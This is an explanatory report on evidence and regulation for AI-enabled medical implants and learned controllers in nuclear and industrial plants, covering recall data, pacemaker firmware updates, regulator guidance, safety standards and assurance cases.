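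Some of an implant's operating record often remains relevant after a software update. If an update changes only the radio software, and the maker can show that it cannot affect the treatment, the treatment record still applies. A retrained network is harder to assess because every parameter may have changed, but the maker can run the old and new networks on the same stored signals. The old record still provides some evidence where their outputs agree, but someone has to decide which network is right where they disagree. If the implant keeps only a small part of its recordings, the maker can compare the networks only on that part. Regulators can approve certain kinds of update in advance, but this approval does not add any operating hours to the record.

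### Recalls of AI-enabled medical devices

Real records are much less complete than these calculations assume. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) checked 950 FDA-cleared AI-enabled devices against the agency's recall database in November 2024. In the United States, a recall can mean a software correction or a warning as well as a product return.

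Sixty of the devices, or 6.3%, had been recalled. Together they accounted for 182 recall events:

| Cause given by the manufacturer | Recall events | Units affected |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong diagnosis or measurement | 109 | 935,063 |
| Delay or loss of function | 44 | 755,647 |
| Physical hazard | 14 | 8,192 |
| Biochemical hazard | 13 | 76,257 |

The remaining two events concerned changes after the device went on sale. The team counted a recall once for every device it covered, so a single fault could account for several of the 182 events. At the end of the study, 108 events were still unresolved, 20 of them after more than three years.

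About 43% of the recall events happened within a year of clearance, roughly twice the proportion reported for all devices cleared through the same route, known as 510(k). This route does not require makers to test a device on people first, and Lee and colleagues suggest that the FDA's process may miss early failures. But many AI devices are recent, and a device that has been on sale for only a year can have only early recalls, which raises the proportion. Most devices are not recalled in their first years, with an estimated 96.6% still without a recall after one year and 91.8% after five.

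Devices with no reported clinical testing had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). A separate analysis of 903 authorised devices also linked missing information about clinical studies to more recalls. It suggested a higher risk for devices that people had used incorrectly, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no effect. Neither analysis proves that better testing would have prevented the recalls, since companies that skip clinical studies may also be less careful in other ways.

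Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recall events. Lee and colleagues suggest that pressure from investors may be a reason. These companies may also sell more units, which would give people more chances to notice a fault. The study adjusted for the type of company, clinical testing, medical specialty and period of clearance, but not for how much hospitals used each device.

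That gap also prevents anyone from calculating a failure rate from the recalls. Three recalls mean something very different for a scanner that hospitals use a million times a year than for one they use a hundred times. The causes in the table also don't show whether the AI was at fault. A chemical hazard almost certainly has nothing to do with a neural network, and a wrong measurement may come from a sensor or from ordinary software. When Healthcare Brew (2025) asked about the study, the US health department said it was "not able to confirm" the numbers, which neither supports nor contradicts them.

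Most AI-enabled devices on the US market analyse images or other diagnostic data, and a person acts on the result. Their recall rate is therefore weak evidence of how often an implant that chooses its own treatment would fail.

### What reporting systems miss

Lee and colleagues left out software updates that the maker did not label as recalls, so their data may miss cases where a company found an error in a network and quietly replaced the network. Another review, covering 27 years of AI device recalls, found that software changes were a substantial cause of recalls, so the unlabelled updates could include both repairs and new faults.

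Individual reports of harm are also hard to interpret. In a 2024 study cited by Lee and colleagues, Handley and colleagues reviewed 429 reports to the FDA about AI-enabled devices. They judged that about a quarter might involve the AI and that about a third contained too little information to tell.

Many errors never lead to a report. When software misses a tumour, the doctor may find it a year later and have no reason to connect the delay with the software. An implant that stimulates at the wrong moment may make a patient with Parkinson's disease feel slightly worse that afternoon, which the disease can also do on its own. The most obvious failures, such as a device that stops working, are the most likely to reach the database, although they may not be the most common.

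Missing reports weaken a clean record by a simple factor. If people report only a fraction $r$ of dangerous failures, then no reports in $n$ hours gives an upper limit of

$$\lambda \approx \frac{3}{rn}$$

If one failure in ten is reported, the fleet of 40,000 implants would have to run for 86 years without a report to support a claimed rate of one failure in a billion hours. Implants that stored the signals around every unusual decision could considerably raise $r$, the fraction of failures reported, but would use more memory and power.

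### Repairing software inside patients

In August 2017 the FDA announced the best-known large repair of implanted software, an update for about 465,000 pacemakers in the United States. St. Jude Medical, which Abbott had bought earlier that year, made the devices. A security flaw could have let someone nearby with commercially available radio equipment change the pacing or drain the battery. Nobody had reported an attack on a patient.

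The new *firmware*, the software stored permanently in the device, made the pacemaker check that any equipment sending it commands was authorised. A clinician had to install it in person by holding a wand over the patient's chest. The transfer took about three minutes, during which the pacemaker ran in a backup mode at 67 beats a minute. For patients whose hearts depended on constant pacing, the FDA advised clinicians to consider doing the update where temporary pacing was available.

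St. Jude's earlier updates provided estimates of what might go wrong. Applied to all 465,000 pacemakers, they give the following numbers:

| Problem | Rate in earlier updates | Expected number of patients |
|---|---|---|
| Update incomplete, old firmware reloaded | 0.161% | about 750 |
| Programmed settings lost | 0.023% | about 107 |
| Complete loss of function | 0.003% | about 14 |

Fourteen pacemaker failures would be a serious harm to accept in fixing a flaw that nobody was known to have used. The risk of an attack was much harder to estimate because it depended on whether anyone would try. The FDA advised patients and doctors to discuss the update. It did not recommend removing the devices as a precaution, because surgery has its own risks.

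A maker can limit the damage from a bad update by sending it to a few patients first, but small groups reveal only common problems. If 1,000 updates all succeed, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%, by the rule of three. Ruling out a rate above 0.003% takes 100,000 successful updates.

The pacemaker update was a relatively easy case because it added a check on who could send commands, which engineers could test separately from the pacing. A new network for an adaptive stimulator might install correctly and then control stimulation less well for some patients than the old one did. The backup mode would protect patients during the three-minute transfer, but it would not protect them from worse treatment in the years afterwards.

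### What nuclear plants use

Language models have spread quickly through the US nuclear industry for office work. IEEE Spectrum reported in October 2026 that nearly all of the country's 94 reactors had been offered AI tools that year and that most had accepted. The article, quoted at length in Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026), describes tools that search past records and help prepare the paperwork that plants produce for every problem, from a cracked pavement to a reactor fault. The two main products give their results to people and have no access to plant operations.

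One of them is the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant, or NIVA. Its developer, Atomic Canyon (2026), made it available to the whole fleet in August after a six-month pilot. It answers questions with references to the source documents, and searches by meaning as well as keyword for reports of similar events at other plants. Atomic Canyon downloaded 53 million pages from the US nuclear regulator to train its models, according to IT之家's *美国核反应堆开始陆续接入 AI*, a Chinese news report. The company's chief executive expects people to keep making operating decisions at plants for a very long time.

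The other supplier's products are becoming more closely involved with plant equipment. In July, Nuclearn (2026) launched a product that combines sensor readings with maintenance records to help engineers diagnose alarms in real time, and said it was already running at several plants. The product can't move a valve, but an engineer who trusts a wrong diagnosis may leave a failing pump in service. In August, the company announced plans to use training simulators to develop support for operators' decisions, but the announcement gives no date for when plants would use it.

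Neither company has published an error rate for these tools. A record without incidents would be weak evidence of reliability, because engineers check the answers and correct some mistakes before they matter. A log of every wrong diagnosis and every relevant report the search missed would be more informative, and a plant could use it to measure the tool's reliability without waiting for an accident. Missed reports are especially hard to count, since an engineer who never sees a document doesn't know it was relevant.

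### Learned controllers in industrial plants

Outside nuclear power, a few learned models operate equipment. In 2018 Google said neural networks were directly controlling the cooling in several of its data centres. Every five minutes, the system collected readings from thousands of sensors, predicted how different settings would affect energy use and chose the most efficient ones within safety limits. The local control system checked each command against its own limits before acting. The AI discarded low-confidence actions, and operators could return to conventional control at any time. Google reported that energy savings grew from 12% to about 30% over nine months.

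In early 2022, a reinforcement-learning controller from the Japanese company Yokogawa ran a distillation column at a chemical plant for 35 days without human intervention. Operators had previously adjusted the column's valves by hand because conventional automatic systems did not control the process well. The developers first tested the controller on a simulated plant, then connected it through the existing control system. The plant's owner adopted it permanently in 2023, after about a year of use.

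These are successes in real plants, and the chemical plant is a stronger test than the low-power reactor experiment at Purdue because the controller ran for so long. But 35 days without a dangerous failure only gives an upper limit of about $3.6 \times 10^{-3}$ failures per hour, and a full year gives $3.4 \times 10^{-4}$. Even the least demanding safety integrity level requires fewer than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours. Demonstrating this at a single plant would take 34 years without one. The companies emphasise energy savings and steady operation in their announcements, but don't report how often a safety limit blocked a command or an operator took over. Those counts would show much sooner how heavily the plant relied on its safeguards.

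## What regulators, standards bodies and safety experts conclude

Regulators can't wait decades for a clean operating record before deciding what to allow, so most of what they have published about AI in plants and implants is expert judgement. It draws on experience with older software and on general arguments about how neural networks fail. It uses almost no failure data from learned controllers, because so few are in use.

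### Advice to plant operators

In December 2025, CISA and eight partner agencies published joint guidance that sorts uses of AI by how close they are to the physical process. It follows the Purdue model, which arranges a plant's systems in levels from 0 (sensors and valves) to 5 (the business network). At level 1, some modern local controllers already run small, pre-trained models that detect anomalies, balance loads or help keep equipment in a known safe state. Language models typically stay at levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data exported from the plant.

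The agencies conclude that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology because they can invent plausible but false answers. The agencies say other kinds of AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently.

The agencies also advise operators to limit AI that controls equipment without a person in the loop, since a problem can escalate before anyone notices it. Where AI changes the control logic, a person should have the chance to intervene, prompted by a safety threshold, a second sensor or a change in the plant's state. Every AI-enabled process should be able to return to conventional automation or manual control, and the operator should decide beforehand how poorly the AI must perform to trigger that return. Manual control depends on staff who can still run the plant by hand, and the agencies warn that heavy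 reliance on AI erodes this skill. They suggest training staff to check the AI's output against other instruments or their own senses.

The guidance is voluntary, and BP and several cybersecurity companies contributed to it. Its worked example involves a fictional company that wants 30 days' warning of generator failures. The warning about language models has good experimental support, including the invented answers in İşcan's test. The advice on human intervention rests more on general engineering experience.

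### What nuclear regulators have said

In *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), the nuclear regulators of Canada (CNSC), the United Kingdom (ONR) and the United States (NRC) classify each use of AI by how serious a failure would be and how independently the AI acts. An AI tool that helps engineers design a safety system could do great harm, but the engineers have time to check its output. An AI that adjusts a protection system in real time leaves no time for that, so either it has to work properly or sturdier equipment has to contain its failures.

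A use of AI that looks harmless can still affect safety. In the regulators' example, an AI system analyses maintenance records for a reactor's turbine and recommends less maintenance. The turbine then has more unexpected shutdowns, each of which can trip the reactor, so the reactor's safety systems have to act more often than their designers intended.

The regulators state that no method currently exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component. That is slightly too strong, because a fixed network's long record on stable inputs does give an upper limit on that probability. But engineers cannot obtain a useful figure before the network goes into service, or one that stays valid when its inputs change. The regulators therefore base the safety of the whole system on its architecture, with the simplest possible conventional technology limiting what the AI can do.

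The regulators also accept that AI can reduce risk. A robot working inside a glove box, a sealed container for handling hazardous material, might occasionally damage the container, but it spares workers a dose of radiation. The paper is not a requirement or official guidance, and each regulator may make its own decision about the same system. The regulators acknowledge that there is little experience of using AI in nuclear safety.

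British regulators have since examined two proposed uses of AI in a *regulatory sandbox*, where companies and regulators work through an idea together before any formal application. ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) reports no fundamental reason why either use is incompatible with existing rules. Those rules set goals instead of prescribing technology, and an operator must show that risks are "as low as reasonably practicable". Both uses involved networks that classify images, so the result is weak evidence about a network that moves control rods. The project's stated aim was to speed up the adoption of AI, and its report is not a formal regulatory position. In a statement the following month, ONR (2026) concluded that the existing framework can safely accommodate a wider range of uses than the industry first proposed.

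Adelard, the safety consultancy that ONR hired, is more cautious. Its *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026) judges that an AI component cannot currently be as reliable as conventional software, because developers can't fully define what the network should do and testing covers too little of what it might do. Adelard considers these obstacles insurmountable with current technology "for all but the simplest applications". An embedded network with five inputs and a proven property may well qualify for that exception, but a language model would not.

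According to the consultancy Adelard, an operator can justify using AI by showing that its failures do no harm, that something else catches them, or that the AI removes a greater risk than it adds. Showing that failures do no harm isn't enough by itself. If every output the system allows is safe, a random number generator would be safe too, so the operator still has to show that the AI does the job better than conventional equipment. Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026) adds that progress depends heavily on research outside the nuclear sector, because the technology is still immature.

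Other nuclear bodies are also at an early stage. Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026) describes an international exercise in which participants prepared a mock safety case for AI that monitors a plant in real time. The NRC is preparing a new AI strategy, according to FedScoop's *NRC to reformulate its AI strategy amid OCIO reorg, other changes*. The NRC's chief AI officer, Caroline Carusone, said the agency needs to understand what an AI system does, "what evidence it supports and how it could fail". The agency itself uses AI mostly for office work.

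### Approving an implant's updates in advance

For an implant, the FDA has to decide how much a maker may change after approval. A change that affects the safety or effectiveness of a high-risk device normally needs a new application. Since the end of 2022, US law has also let the agency approve some changes in advance through a *predetermined change control plan*. The FDA issued final guidance on these plans for AI-enabled devices in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. The process works as follows:

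1. The maker lists the specific changes it expects to make, such as retraining a network on recordings from more patients.
2. For each change, it writes a protocol that fixes the data, the retraining method, the tests, the pass marks and the way the update will reach users.
3. It assesses the benefits and risks of each change, alone and in combination with the others, and explains how the protocol controls the risks.
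4. The FDA reviews the plan as part of the application for the device.
5. When the maker later wants to release an update, it follows the protocol. A version that passes every test can go out without another application. A version that fails can't go out under the plan, and neither can a change that the plan doesn't cover.

A plan for a brain stimulator might let the maker retrain the network as long as the signals and current limits stay the same. The plan could not normally extend the device to a different disease, because changes should stay within the device's intended use.

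These plans suit software that reads scans better than they suit a closed-loop controller. A maker can run the old and new versions of scan-reading software on the same stored images and compare the results. For a closed-loop brain stimulator, stored recordings show only how the brain responded to the current the old network set. If the new network would have set a different current, the recording after that point can't show how the brain would have responded. A useful protocol would therefore need a good simulator or a small trial for each update.

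A second FDA document, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, covers the rest of a device's life. The January 2025 draft recommended that makers describe their training data, report performance for different groups of patients and plan how to monitor the device after sale. FDA guidance recommends ways to meet the law but doesn't bind companies. Neither document sets an acceptable rate of dangerous failures, so reviewers have to judge that for each device.

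### European rules after the 2026 delay

The European Union's AI Act places the strictest duties on "high-risk" systems. Its list of high-risk uses includes AI that serves as a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. AI in a medical device is also high-risk if an independent body must assess the device before sale, as it must for active implants.

The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that an amending law has postponed these duties. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems on the Act's own list, including those in utilities, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as implants. The European Commission had proposed a delay largely because the technical standards companies needed were late, so the new dates are not evidence that the risk is lower than lawmakers first thought.

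When the duties apply, developers will have to manage risks, control the quality of training data, keep logs and make human oversight possible. The Act's example of oversight is a "stop" button that halts the system in a safe state. An adaptive brain stimulator could return to constant current, but a defibrillator has no comparable safe state. Like the FDA's change plans, the Act allows a system that keeps learning after sale to change without a new assessment if the maker specified the changes at the first one.

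Implants remain regulated during the delay. The EU's medical device rules put active implants in the highest risk class and require an independent body to review their design and clinical evidence. Utilities don't need equivalent approval for each piece of control software, so the delay probably matters more for them, although other safety and cybersecurity rules still apply. In December 2025 the Commission proposed moving medical devices to a part of the AI Act where most high-risk duties would not apply to them directly.

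### What the safety standards permit

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508, the standard that defines the safety integrity levels, lists "artificial intelligence – fault correction" as "not recommended" at SIL 2 and above. The term means using AI to decide how a system should respond to a fault. Engineers sometimes describe the standard as banning AI, but a developer can still use such a technique by explaining why and getting the assessor's agreement. A larger obstacle is that the standard expects developers to trace software back to written requirements, which nobody can do for the individual parameters of a network.

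The standard has looser requirements for a controller that is separate from the safety system. A plant owner can treat such a controller as ordinary equipment if its possible failures are understood and the owner doesn't claim a dangerous failure rate below one per 100,000 hours (about 11 years). The owner still needs evidence for whatever rate the safety case assumes. A learned controller with a short record could therefore be acceptable if the owner assumes that it fails often and installs a stronger safety system.

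ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report published in 2024, classifies each AI application by where the AI is used and by how well engineers can assure the technology.

| Where the AI is used | Example |
|---|---|
| Inside a safety function | A network that decides when to shut a valve |
| Only during development | A tool that helps write or test safety software |
| Outside the safety function, but able to affect it | A controller that makes the safety system act more often |
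| Separated so that it cannot affect the safety function | A network that only forecasts electricity prices |

Class I technology can meet existing safety standards. Class II technology needs additional methods, which engineers can identify. For Class III, nobody yet knows which methods would be enough. The one-input classifier in Louie and colleagues' walking implant could plausibly be in Class I, because it amounts to a threshold. A small network with proven properties fits Class II, and a language model that makes safety decisions fits Class III.

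The technical report sets no requirements, so a company can't certify a product against it. ISO and IEC have been developing a more formal specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. CISA and its partners note that international AI standards mostly suit office computing. In 2024, the CNSC, ONR and NRC thought that agreed AI standards for nuclear plants were unlikely in the near future.

### Building an assurance case

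In 2021, researchers at the University of York published AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method for building an assurance case around a trained network. It has six stages:

1. Define the network's role in the wider system and the safety requirements it has to meet.
2. Turn these into requirements that developers can measure, such as the largest acceptable error and the amount of noise the network must tolerate.
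3. Show that the data are relevant, accurate, complete and balanced enough for those requirements.
4. Explain how the developers chose and trained the network.
5. Verify it with tests or proofs, using data that the developers have not seen.
6. Show that it still meets the requirements once it is installed in the real system.

Each stage produces evidence and an argument linking it to a claim. If developers find a problem at a later stage, they go back to an earlier one. The method mainly addresses networks that learn from labelled examples before they go into service, so it would need some adaptation for a controller trained by reinforcement learning.

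As an illustration, suppose a maker wants to replace the two thresholds in an adaptive brain stimulator with a network of 20,000 parameters. Once a second, the network reads the strength of several brain rhythms and chooses a current between limits set by a clinician. The top claim is that patients come to no more serious harm than they would with constant stimulation. It could rest on six smaller claims:

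| Claim | Evidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| The current stays between the clinician's limits | Tests of a separate limiting circuit | The right limits may change with the patient's drugs |
| Patients can tolerate any sequence of currents between those limits | Clinic sessions at both limits, and a cap on how fast the current can change | Nobody can test every sequence |
| The network raises the current when the diseased rhythm stays strong | A proof for the exact quantised network | The rhythm may not follow this patient's symptoms |
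| The network works on patients outside the training data | Tests on recordings from new patients | Rare brain signals, and electrodes that move over the years |
| The implant runs the network that the developers tested | Checks of the stored parameters, and fault injection | Faults in the processor or in the software that prepares the signal |
| The implant returns to constant current when its input is unreliable | Tests with missing, noisy and artificial signals | A false signal that looks normal |

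The first two claims do most to limit the harm, because if both hold, a network that chooses currents badly can only make the patient's symptoms or side effects somewhat worse. The second claim needs more evidence than makers might expect, because a faulty network could hold the current at the lower limit for weeks. A trial could test that claim by keeping volunteers at the lower limit for several days under supervision. The maker would also need a blinded comparison with constant stimulation to show that the network helps.

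Small doubts about each claim can add up to a large doubt about the whole case. If a reviewer has a doubt $d_i$ about each of the six claims, and the top claim needs all of them, then

$$P(\text{all six are true}) \ge 1 - \sum_{i=1}^{6} d_i$$

If a reviewer has 5% doubt about each claim, confidence in the whole argument is only guaranteed to be at least 70%. To guarantee 95%, the average doubt has to be below 0.84%. Adding up the doubts also leaves out any harm that the developers didn't think of, since nobody has written a claim about it. An independent reviewer should therefore look for missing claims as well as weak evidence.

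### The case for learned control behind independent protection

Engineers already let people and ordinary control software run dangerous processes, although both make mistakes. The plant is acceptably safe because a separate system intervenes when they do. Supporters of learned controllers would treat these controllers the same way. They can cite benefits in real plants, such as the energy savings in Google's data centres, and the operating data that only real use can provide.

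Zheng and colleagues develop this approach for systems that include large AI models. They argue that a model's good test score doesn't establish that the complete system is safe, because information can be lost or distorted each time one component passes it to another. They therefore propose that each learned component come with a written contract stating the conditions it needs, such as sensor quality, and the properties its outputs should have. Large general-purpose models would help interpret sensor data and draft specifications, but would not control the equipment directly. These are proposals for research, and they list several unsolved problems, including how to combine different kinds of evidence.

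### The case for conventional or fully verified software

Others would allow only conventional or fully verified software in a safety function. Simple systems have fewer unknown ways to fail. Nobody can memorise a neural network, but the CNSC, ONR and NRC point out that reactor operators can memorise conventional logic circuits and readily notice when one misbehaves.

Simple methods can also perform well, as the PID controller did in the Michigan reactor simulation and the higher threshold did in the defibrillator trial. A few lines of code can enforce many safety rules directly.

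This position could still allow a network small enough for a proof to cover everything that matters. But it helps little where nobody can write the rule, and Adelard notes that developers usually turn to AI for control because a complete specification is so hard to write. Conventional software can also contain hidden faults that affect every unit, as the Boeing 787's generator counter did.

For plants, the first two positions overlap, because both would keep the emergency shutdown system conventional. They conflict more sharply over implants. A plant's safety system can stop the process without the controller's help, but an implant keeps a patient safe partly by choosing the right treatment.

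### The case against waiting

Patients can also suffer because a regulator withholds a better treatment. In the ADAPT-PD trial, people using the dual-threshold mode gained an average of 1.3 hours a day of well-controlled symptoms. If a future learned controller brought a similar gain to 10,000 people, each year of delay would cost them

$$10{,}000 \times 365 \times 1.3 \approx 4.7 \text{ million hours}$$

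of good time. These patients would not appear in any recall database. US law reflects this concern by requiring the FDA to weigh a device's probable benefits against its probable risks, so a maker doesn't have to prove that failure is impossible.

The argument for early access depends on evidence of benefit, however, and ADAPT-PD could not establish how much of the 1.3 hours came from the adaptive controller. That controller also used thresholds, and a neural network would have to improve on those to justify its extra complexity. The argument is strongest for patients whom existing treatment doesn't help.

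### Whether a monitor is enough

The less a monitor can measure, the more a protected system still depends on trust in the network. Adelard describes three kinds of monitor, which check a network's inputs, internal state or outputs, and finds weaknesses in each. A monitor that looks for unfamiliar inputs usually depends on the same training data as the network, so it may fail on the same inputs. Adelard advises against relying heavily on such monitors. It also warns that a network's confidence score is not a probability and should not go into a reliability calculation.

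Output monitors are more dependable when the safe range is simple. A vessel has a maximum temperature, which a thermometer can measure. An implant can measure its own current just as easily, but it has no sensor that measures whether the patient is getting the right treatment. Independent protection therefore works well against most of the dangers in a well-instrumented plant, but in an implant it prevents harmful currents and not poor treatment.

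### Whether a person can step in

The time a person has to intervene depends on how quickly a wrong output causes harm. If a vessel heats by 2 °C a second and an operator takes 30 seconds to notice and respond, the temperature rises by 60 °C in that time. Automatic protection has to handle a rise that fast. The slow control rods in El-Genk and Schriener's reactor design might give an attentive operator time to act. The current in a dual-threshold brain stimulator also changes slowly, over minutes, but the patient may be asleep.

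Adelard expects that nuclear plants will mostly need a person to approve the AI's important decisions. It also warns that companies may use that person as a "liability sink", someone who takes the blame for errors they had no realistic chance of catching. The CNSC, ONR and NRC describe how an operator can stop checking a system because it is usually right. Reviewing a daily summary is more realistic than approving every action in a fast loop, and it could reveal a slow decline in performance, but it can't stop a sudden failure.

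### Weighing a known benefit against an unknown risk

Suppose a new controller gives each patient 1.3 extra good hours a day, or about 475 a year, and 60 people use it for a year without a serious failure. By the rule of three, the risk of such a failure could still be as high as 5% a year. If a failure costs the patient $H$ good hours, the benefit is certain to exceed the expected harm only when

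$$475 > 0.05 \times H \quad\Longrightarrow\quad H < 9{,}500 \text{ hours}$$

At 16 waking hours a day, that is about 1.6 years. The trial would therefore justify using the controller if the worst failure caused a month of poor symptoms, but not if a failure might kill the patient. After 3,400 patient-years without a serious failure, the limit on $H$ would rise to about 92 years of waking time, and even a small risk of death could be acceptable.

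The true rate may be far lower than 5%. Those who emphasise the harm of waiting would use a best estimate, while those who want conventional software would plan for the upper limit. More patients, longer follow-up and a design that limits the worst possible failure would all bring the two figures closer together.

Consent also affects how much uncertainty is acceptable. Doctors can tell a patient with severe symptoms what they don't yet know, and the patient can decide to take the risk. People who live near a reactor or drink a city's water have no such choice, and they may gain little from a more efficient controller. A regulator could therefore reasonably accept an uncertain failure rate in an implant but not in a waterworks.
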